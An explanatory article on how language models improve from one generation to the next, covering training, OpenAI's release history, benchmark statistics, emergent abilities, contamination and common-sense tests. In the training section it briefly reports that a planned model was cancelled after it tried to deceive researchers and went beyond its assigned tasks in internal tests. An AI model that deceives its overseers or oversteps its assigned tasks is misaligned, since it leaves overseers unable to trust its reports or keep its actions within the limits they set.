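# How much language models improve from one generation to the next on common-sense and professional tasks

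## What is a generation of language models, and what changes between generations?

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respectively, on such models. Each company releases new numbered models every few months. A major release, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 or GPT-5 in OpenAI's series, is a generation. A smaller release between generations, such as GPT-5.4, is an intermediate release.

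New models rarely improve by the same amount on every task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model of that name in September 2026, compares its scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. The score on one test of scientific work at a computer's command line rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, while the score on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test, rose from 59.9% to 60.3%. So each kind of task, such as common-sense reasoning, legal work or question answering, needs its own account of how large the changes between generations are, how people measure them, and what their pace indicates about future models.

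### How a language model works and how developers train it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on words like "located". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a whole essay or contract.

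A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of OpenAI's series by Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026). GPT-6 Astra's holds 1,050,000 tokens, about 500 times as many, according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, which predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns geography and contract law without being taught them as subjects, because knowing them makes the next token easier to predict.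 Pretraining also largely fixes the date when a model's knowledge ends, which for GPT-6 Astra is 30 April 2026. A lawyer who asks about a statute from June 2026 has to paste it in or let the model search for it.

After pretraining alone, a model continues documents. If asked how long a person has to appeal a judgment, it may well respond with five more questions instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is the later training that makes such a model useful. OpenAI developed an influential version for InstructGPT, a 2022 descendant of GPT-3. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer people would prefer, and OpenAI used those predictions as scores for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more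 likely. The resulting model followed users' intentions better than GPT-3 and produced fewer falsehoods.

Two releases can share the expensive first stage, pretraining, and differ only in what the developer did afterwards. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. It had done better than earlier models on complex tasks but worse on tests of whether its actions matched the user's intent. OpenAI still plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, the model that pretraining produces, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

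Developers make reasoning models through a further use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, outlines how OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before it answers, sometimes in a long chain of working. Through this training, the model learns to try different strategies and catch its own mistakes. The working is made of tokens, like any other output, so producing it takes time and costs money. Developers therefore offer effort settings that let users choose how much working the model does. A reasoning model's ability thus depends partly on how much computing the user devotes to each question, as well as on its training.

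Scaffolding is everything around the model, including search tools, standing instructions, and the software that lets it open files or run programs. For practical purposes, a model that answers a legal question from memory is a different research tool from the same model with a database of cases to search. Scaffolding can be as little as a paragraph of text. For one coding test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra instructions much like those in its own coding product, which included avoiding needless test files and following the conventions of the existing code. The score appeared under the model's name alone, with the instructions in a footnote.

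### The releases from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

The table lists OpenAI's main releases alongside the Claude and Gemini models released closest to them. Anthropic and Google number their models too, and add names such as Opus or Flash for the different lines.

| Date | OpenAI release | What was new | Claude and Gemini models of about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Attempted tasks without special training for them, though not yet well | |
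| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Far more parameters; could pick up a task from a few examples | |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 | Instruction-following in conversation | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Higher accuracy; images as input | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Text, sound and images in one model | |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | First reasoning model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | Context of about a million tokens and better tool use (GPT-4.1); stronger reasoning (o3) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
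| August 2025 | GPT-5 | A fast model and a reasoning model under one name | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Better work with spreadsheets and long documents | Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 (both November 2025) |
| March and April 2026 | GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5 | Direct use of a computer (GPT-5.4) | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Three named tiers of ability and price | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 |
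| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest training run; faster and more accurate computer use | Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Better results from fewer tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Developers changed different things in each generation. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, they mostly increased scale. Both models predict text from left to right, but GPT-3 was large enough that a handful of worked examples in the prompt could often replace further training, as Kaliaperumal (2026) explains in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, a history of the field since 2018. GPT-3 was still awkward to use because the user had to lay out a pattern for it to continue. With GPT-3.5, people could tell the model what they wanted, which Afridi and colleagues regard as its main advance, ahead of any gain in accuracy.

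Reasoning models began as a separate line. AI News Today, an unofficial list of releases, dates o1-preview to 12 September 2024, and for almost a year OpenAI sold its "o" models alongside GPT-4o and its successors. GPT-5 combined the two lines. It consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that sent each request to one or the other based on how hard the request looked, what tools it needed and whether the user had asked for careful thought. People disagree about how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4, and the answer depends heavily on the measure.

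Scale became prominent again with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was also the first OpenAI model for which other models did a significant part of the supervision during training. In its launch post, OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research (work on making a model do what its users intend) together. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a score's rise between two generations came from each of these, or from the scaffolding.

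### Why "generation" is a loose unit

Developers choose the numbers on their models. Before the launch, OpenAI had not decided whether to release Astra as GPT-6 or as something like GPT-5.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*. Had it picked the lower number, the same model would count as an intermediate release, and the fifth generation would look much more impressive. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's rule has been that the full number, including the decimal, identifies the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna identify tiers, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. By that rule, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are separate generations, although in the more usual sense they are intermediate releases within the same one.

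The intervals between generations are uneven too. About 15 months passed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, 34 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, 29 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and only 13 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two generations with equal gains could therefore differ more than twofold in their speed of improvement. Commercial rivalry also affects release dates. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 by only a month, after an internal push to answer Google's Gemini 3, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'*. The most recent pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out on 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

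A single name can also cover several models. GPT-5.6 came in three tiers, each with several effort settings, and Kaliaperumal analyses fifteen of these combinations, which differ in ability and cost. The cheapest tier, Luna, beat the older GPT-5.5 on many professional tasks, but it scored 41.3% on a test of recalling details from very long texts, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. Someone who took Luna to represent GPT-5.6 would conclude that long-text recall had collapsed between the two releases, but they would be comparing a budget model with a flagship.

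Models also change while keeping their names. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes to the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's answers in February 2026 and of GPT-5.5 Instant's in May. The GPT-6 Astra system card warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may not match the figures originally published. The launch post adds that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one available to developers, and that each score it reports is the best achieved at any effort level. Few users run a model at the best setting for a given test, so their results will often be somewhat lower.

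Generations can still be compared, but "GPT-5 against GPT-6" doesn't fully describe an experiment. A usable description gives the exact model and tier, the effort setting, the date of the test and the tools available.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

Most comparisons between generations rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a researcher writes 200 questions about everyday situations, each with four possible answers. One reads: "Maria leaves an ice cube in a warm pan for an hour. What is in the pan?" Random guessing would score about 25%. An older model gets 120 right, or 60%, and its successor gets 180, or 90%.

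For comparison, the researcher asks 50 adults the same questions, and they average 94%. This average is the human baseline, the score of a specified group of people on the same test. It applies only to that group under those conditions. If the adults had been tired and in a hurry, they might have averaged 88%, and the newer model would have been "above human level" without having changed.

Now suppose that the researcher made mistakes, and that for 6 of the 200 questions the answer key is wrong. Someone who reasons perfectly will then score 97%. The next two models get 192 and 193 right. They are half a percentage point apart, and a single ambiguous question could reverse their order. The second may be far better than the first at anything harder than ice cubes, but this test has no room left to show it. That is saturation: the best scores lie so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer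 separates the models. (A high score can also mean that the questions had found their way into the training data, which is called contamination.)

Real benchmarks also stop distinguishing between strong models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects, has an estimated human-expert level of 89.8%. By 2024 four strong models scored within four points of one another on it, and some sites that rank models have since stopped counting it. Kaliaperumal estimates that MMLU was useful for roughly four years and GLUE, an earlier collection of language-understanding tests, for about two. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair faults in real software, also seems likely to last about two years. Because generations arrive one to three years apart, a single benchmark will seldom stay informative for more than two or three of them, so anyone comparing GPT-3 with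 GPT-6 has to find a way to link several tests.

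## How is the difference between two generations measured?

To compare two generations on a benchmark, a tester gives both models the same questions, grades the answers by the same rule and subtracts the older model's score from the newer one's. The main difficulty is keeping everything else equal, including the tools and the reasoning effort. Equal effort can mean allowing both models the same amount of reasoning, allowing both the same cost per question, or running each at its best setting, as OpenAI did for the GPT-6 Astra launch. These choices can produce quite different gaps between the same two models.

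Even an identical prompt may favour one of the models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Testing a small and a large model with only the step-by-step prompt would therefore show a wider gap than testing them with the ordinary one. It is probably safest to report two comparisons, one with the same prompt for both models and one with the best prompt found for each.

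Published scores for an older model may come from a different grader, a different prompt or a subset of the questions, so it's better to rerun the old model alongside the new one if the developer hasn't withdrawn it. Each model should also answer each question several times, because the software picks tokens partly at random and a model that is right on one run can be wrong on the next.

### Points, errors and odds

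There are three common ways to state a gain. The percentage-point gain is the later score minus the earlier one. Error reduction is the fraction of the older model's mistakes that have gone. The change in odds compares the ratio of right to wrong answers before and after. The same five-point gain looks very different under the three measures, depending on where it starts:

| Change in score | Percentage-point gain | Fall in errors | Odds multiplied by |
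|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 5 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 2.1 |

At 50% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 1, and at 55% they are 1.2 to 1. At 90% they are 9 to 1, and at 95% they are 19 to 1, which is 2.1 times as high. A company could accurately describe the rise from 90% to 95% as half as many errors, and a sceptic could accurately describe it as only five percentage points.

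The best measure depends on how the model is used. In every row, someone who gives the model 100 tasks gets five more done. Someone who has to correct its mistakes has half as many to correct in the last row, but nearly as many as before in the first. Odds have the advantage of treating right and wrong answers alike, so a rise from 5% to 10% changes them by the same factor as a rise from 90% to 95%. This is one reason item response models, which place many tests on a single scale, use odds.

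GPT-6 Astra's rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on the test of scientific work at a command line is large on any of these measures. The score rose 42 points, errors fell 54% and the odds of success rose 6.3-fold. A model that started at 90% would have the same rise in odds if it gained only eight points, to about 98%.

Error reduction and odds become less reliable near the top of the scale. If faults in the answer key cap the score at 97%, a rise from 90% to 95% gains five of the seven points still available. This removes 71% of the avoidable mistakes, rather than the 50% calculated from a maximum of 100%. Chance also has a larger effect when there are few mistakes. On a 200-question test, a score of 95% means ten mistakes, so one lucky guess changes the error count by a tenth.

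### How much of a gap could be chance?

Suppose an older model gets 160 of 200 questions right (80%) and its successor gets 170 (85%). With another 200 questions of the same kind, the gap might have been two points or eight. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error measures how far a score on the sample typically lies from the score on the whole pool. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, on *n* questions marked right or wrong, it is

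SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

This gives 2.8 percentage points for the older model and 2.5 for the newer one. In about 95% of samples, the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the pool score, so the older model's 80% is compatible with anything from about 74% to 86%. If the tester knows only the two totals, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE(gap) = √( SE(old)² + SE(new)² )

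which comes to 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the five-point gain then runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, and the newer model may be no better at all.

But both models answered the same 200 questions, so a tester who kept the individual results can learn more by comparing the models question by question. Suppose the newer model got 14 questions right that the older one had missed, and missed 4 that the older one had got right. The two models did equally well on the other 182. The tester scores each question +1 if only the newer model got it right, −1 if only the older one did, and 0 otherwise, then takes the average. The gain is still five points, but the standard error of these differences is only 2.1 points, and the interval runs from 1 to 9. This method, called a paired comparison, turns an inconclusive result into fairly good evidence of progress in this example.

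Pairing works because a batch of hard questions lowers both scores together, and subtracting question by question removes what the two models share. In symbols, with *r* for the correlation between the models' results on the same questions,

SE(gap) = √( SE(old)² + SE(new)² − 2*r* × SE(old) × SE(new) )

The more the two models' mistakes fall on the same questions, the larger *r* is and the smaller the standard error. If the newer model had instead gained 30 questions and lost 20, the net gain would still be five points, but the standard error would be 3.5 points and the result would again be inconclusive.

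Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these effects on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance threshold if the tester has only their totals. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. For readers who see only a published table, Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a gap is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score. By that rule, a gap on the 200-question test above should be roughly 5.5 points before a reader believes it.

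A model's score varies with both the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variation from the answers. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance (the standard error squared) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. Error bars that come only from rerunning a model on the same questions are too narrow because they leave out the variation from the choice of questions. Wang finds this mistake in the paper behind Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with fewer than 100 questions.

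Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. With the temperature turned all the way down, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that reruns can't remove. It also means testing the model at a setting people may not use.

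The standard error needs a further correction when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss several at once. Miller calculates a standard error for an Anthropic model's DROP score of 0.44 points if every question is treated as independent and 1.34 points if the grouping is taken into account. A legal test with several questions about one set of facts could have the same problem.

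These corrections can change which model appears better. Miller imagines two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 points on a multilingual mathematics test, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on another mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead is reliable, because that test has 5,000 questions. The coding test has only 164, and the multilingual test repeats the same 250 questions in several languages, so both of Dreadnought's leads could easily be due to chance.

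Miller also derives the number of questions that a paired comparison needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest gap worth detecting and *V* is the variance of the question-by-question differences. 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With *V* at 1/9 and a gap of three points, the test needs 969 questions, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. But that calculation assumes no randomness in the answers. With one answer per question and the amount of randomness Miller assumes elsewhere in the article, *V* rises to 4/9 and the test needs nearly 3,900 questions.

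Many tests of difficult, realistic work are far smaller than this, partly because each task is expensive to write. Difficulty makes up for small size only in extreme cases. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because luck would be an unlikely explanation. Once models succeed on a fair share of the tasks, the usual statistical limits of a small sample apply.

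### How a scoring rule can turn steady progress into a jump

Even a gap too large to be chance can misrepresent how fast models are improving. Suppose a task has ten steps and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. A model that is right on 90% of steps completes 35% of tasks. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. If these were three successive generations, accuracy per step would rise nine points from first to last, while the test score would rise 55.

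Longer tasks exaggerate the effect. With a hundred steps, the same three models would complete about 0.003%, 0.6% and 37% of tasks. Anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that the first two generations couldn't do the work and that the third suddenly could.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real mistakes aren't independent. If a model gets 90% of steps right and all its mistakes fall in the same tenth of the tasks, it completes 90% of the tasks, not 35%. A tester therefore has to measure both the share of steps a model gets right and the share of tasks it completes, instead of calculating one from the other.

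Which figure is better depends on its purpose. Tests of legal work use all-pass scores because a contract with one disastrous clause may be worth nothing to a client. Accuracy per step is more useful for judging how fast the model itself is changing and when it might become good enough.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the sudden jumps in language models' scores come from scoring rules. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near chance as models grow, then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives an example from earlier work on three-digit addition. Models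 with 6 billion and 13 billion parameters scored 1% and 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

Wei and colleagues also give the example of a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and much the same design, later scored above chance.

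Wei and colleagues also recognized that scoring rules could hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answer was already rising at model sizes where scores were still flat. They doubted that scoring rules fully explained the jumps, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers to ignore.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring was the main cause of the apparent sudden jumps in ability. They looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the expected text, and the other only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. When they rescored the same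 arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by counting how many tokens needed changing, the sudden jump became a fairly smooth climb. They also wrote more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly above chance.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model writes 2,724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that scores on some tasks, including a French-to-English translation test, had jumped even with partial credit. The arithmetic objection is stronger if the question is whether anyone could rely on the model's sums than if it is whether the model was improving before it got them right.

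Later experiments support a position between the two. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on twelve tests with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common-sense reasoning, scores rose smoothly from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, the exam-style test, they stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until the loss fell to around 2.2, then began to climb. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave the correct option. So the same improvement in a model may appear as steady progress on common-sense questions and a late surge on exam questions.

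Multiple-choice scores can also track training compute less closely than the probability a model gives the correct answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions through five families of models. On one science test, the raw log-probability of the correct answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when only the probability shared among the listed options was counted, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the link further. A model's choice also depends on how much probability it gives the wrong options, which changes erratically as models grow. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives credit for degrees of confidence, didn't restore the predictability.

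Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance affects the outcome of training itself. They trained hundreds of small models on tasks such as addition, changing only the random starting point. At some sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing almost completely. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. The clusters remained under continuous measures of error. The team found the same pattern on MMLU after resetting the upper part of a small existing model 80 times and retraining it. Nobody has repeated such an experiment on a frontier model, since that would mean paying for the same training run many times.

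According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the current view is that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers still can't tell in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's inner workings. Most of this evidence compares models of different sizes, but generations also differ in their data and post-training, so it applies to them only loosely. Still, it is a good reason to report a partial-credit score alongside an all-or-nothing one whenever a new generation seems to have improved sharply.

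### Testing for contamination

A newer model may also score higher because the test was in its training data. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. Copies and worked solutions accumulate the longer a benchmark is online, so contamination tends to raise the later generation's scores more. The prompts that Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus published in 2020 to show GPT-3's failures of common sense could inflate later models' scores in this way. Outsiders seldom see the training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the scores.

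The easiest way to test for memorisation is to change the questions. If the tester moves Maria's ice cube from the warm pan to a tray in the freezer, a model that reasons will answer "ice", and one that has memorised the original may still answer "water". The change should alter the correct answer, because a memorised answer would still be correct if the question were only paraphrased. A lower score doesn't prove contamination, because models are sensitive to wording even on questions they have never seen, and the new version may be harder.

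Private questions avoid the problem as long as they stay private. But outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes, and anyone who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the questions to that developer. Questions written after a model's training cut-off are easier to share. A question about a judgment from June 2026, for example, can't have been in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining data. But the tester has to switch off web search and write new questions for later models. New questions may also closely resemble old ones, or differ from them in difficulty.

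Testing both generations on both the public and the fresh questions partly controls for differences in difficulty. Suppose the older model scores 70% on the public questions and 68% on the fresh ones, while the newer model scores 90% and 78%. The older model's small drop suggests that the fresh questions are only slightly harder. The newer model gains 20 points on the public questions but only 10 on the fresh ones, so up to half of its apparent progress may come from contamination. But with 200 questions in each set, the standard error of the 10-point difference between those gains is about 6 points if the models' scores are treated as independent. A difference this large could therefore be due to chance, and finding no contamination in a small study doesn't rule it out.

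### Gains and losses behind a single score

Rewording questions can also show how stable a model's answers are. In October 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues used this method in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* to study how results on individual questions change when a model changes. They took between 106 and 902 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, and had a language model write alternative wordings. Two other models and another automatic check removed any that altered the meaning, and human annotators agreed with these decisions in 97% to 98% of the cases they examined. A typical question ended up with seven to ten wordings.

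The researchers define a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares across the benchmark. Two models with different profiles can both average 50% if one is right on every wording of half the questions and the other is right on half the wordings of every question. The median model answered 37% of the MMLU questions correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others.

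The researchers then compared profiles before and after 119 changes. Of these, 48 were moves to a larger model, 30 switched on a reasoning mode, 21 added a prompt asking for step-by-step work and 20 used software to improve the prompt. The clearest case is the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on MMLU. Switching it on lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, from 70.1% to 67.1%, averaged over six model sizes, but 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less so. The share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 6.2 points even though the share answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points.

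Some of this movement is noise, since the accessibility of between 5.5% and 11.6% of GSM8K questions changed when the researchers reran four models with identical settings. Switching on the reasoning mode changed it for 27% of GSM8K questions, well above that range, but they didn't repeat the identical-settings check on MMLU. The changes they tested were also not between successive generations, and most of the models were small.

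The study includes one pair of successive releases, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Their average accessibility on MMLU differed by no more than 0.1 points, so an ordinary comparison would show no progress. But when given five wordings of a question, the newer model was 9.3 points more likely to get at least one right, and the older model was 10.0 points more likely to get all five right. The newer release would therefore suit someone who can check answers and try again, while someone who needs the same correct answer every time would be better served by the older one.

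## How much better have models become at common-sense reasoning?

Common-sense reasoning means using everyday knowledge to draw conclusions that nobody has stated. A listener who hears that Anna lent Ben her only umbrella and then walked home in a storm knows that she got wet. People rarely write down such obvious things, so critics of language models have often looked for failures of common sense as signs that a program trained on text doesn't understand what it writes.

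The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis look for six kinds of failure. Marcus lists them in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) as errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, errors in tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. Knowing that a dead cow won't recover takes biological reasoning, working out how to get a wide table through a narrow doorway takes physical reasoning, and knowing that a lawyer shouldn't wear a bathing suit to court takes social reasoning.

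### Winograd schemas, HellaSwag and WinoGrande

Hector Levesque proposed the best-known early test of common-sense reasoning in 2011. It uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", each followed by a question about what a word like "it" means. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Both versions have the same grammar, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers to answer correctly. The usual collection has 273 schemas.

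In HellaSwag (2019), a model reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the most plausible of four continuations. Software wrote the wrong continuations, and the test's designers kept those that models at the time mistook for the right one. WinoGrande, from the same year, has about 44,000 problems in the style of Winograd schemas. Its designers filtered out many that a program could solve from word associations alone.

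| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 50% | 70.7% | 88.3% | | | about 92% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | about 51% | 79.3% | 85.5% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | about 58% | 77.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 94.0% |

Models were already scoring close to the maximum on Winograd schemas when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Those with extra training on similar problems had passed 90% the year before. OpenAI found about half of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, although the model scored only 2.6 points lower on the ones it hadn't seen. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later paper co-written by Davis and Marcus, accepted that models had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense.

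HellaSwag remained a useful test until 2023, when GPT-4 came within 0.3 points of the human baseline. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the score rose 16 points, errors fell 77% and the odds of a right answer rose 5.3-fold. On WinoGrande, the score rose 10 points, errors fell 44% and the odds doubled. These comparisons are approximate because OpenAI gave the two models different numbers of worked examples in the prompts. Models still had some room to improve on WinoGrande, but by 2025 developers rarely reported results for either test when they launched a flagship model.

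### Eighty prompts, two years apart

Davis and Marcus tested whether GPT-3 would write sensible answers itself, rather than just recognise them as in a multiple-choice test. In August 2020 they published an article attacking GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*, along with the results of 157 tests. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so someone who had access let them use it.

The prompts were short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, the narrator adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the narrator has left clothes at the dry cleaner's, hasn't collected them yet, and asks where they are. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes."

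In June 2022 Davis and Marcus repeated the exercise on text-davinci-002, an intermediate release that followed instructions better. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they counted an answer as a success only if it had no errors of content and no serious faults of style. Answers with a serious style fault counted as flawed, as did far-fetched ones.

| Grade | 157 tests in 2020 | 80 tests in 2022 |
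|---|---|---|
| Successes | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Flawed answers | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Failures | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |

The gain of about five points is well within sampling error. By the usual formula, the standard errors are 4.0 and 5.6 points for the two success rates and 6.9 for the gap, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 18. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat different. The 157 runs in 2020 came from only about 80 prompts, nearly all of them run at two settings, and running one prompt twice gives less information than running two different prompts, which widens the interval. But the same prompts were used in both years, so a paired comparison would narrow it. Even by Wang's rule of thumb for paired results, a gap on 80 prompts would need to be about 11 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

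Grading is another source of doubt, because many of the decisions were close and a difference of five percentage points on 80 prompts is four answers. One prompt described a diner with cold tomato soup and no spoon. The model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, a fork or a straw, and Davis and Marcus marked the answer wrong because of the fork. A more lenient grader would have reported a higher score in 2022, and possibly in 2020 as well.

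Davis and Marcus did see improvements that don't show in the totals. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers, stayed on the subject, made subtler mistakes and answered more consistently from one run to the next. But it got some prompts wrong that the older model had got right. One began, "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join." The models had to complete a sentence giving the number of frogs. The older model wrote "seven" in 2020, and the newer one wrote "5" in 2022.

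They argued that such losses are to be expected. Developers release a model if it does better on average at whatever they measure, and training does not guarantee that it will still solve every problem its predecessor could.

### The dispute with Scott Alexander

The blogger Scott Alexander had just come to a much more favourable view of the same model. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), he gave it nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2 and six from the attack on GPT-3, all of which the earlier models had failed. It got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the grader was, and scored four and a half out of six on the others. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five, while the new model gave it as three.

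Alexander described a cycle in which a developer releases an impressive model, a critic finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence, and within a year or two a larger model of much the same design can do them. The critic then finds slightly harder tasks. Alexander concluded that none of the published failures had identified the ability that Marcus said language models lack, since each had disappeared with more scale, but he said this didn't prove Marcus wrong.

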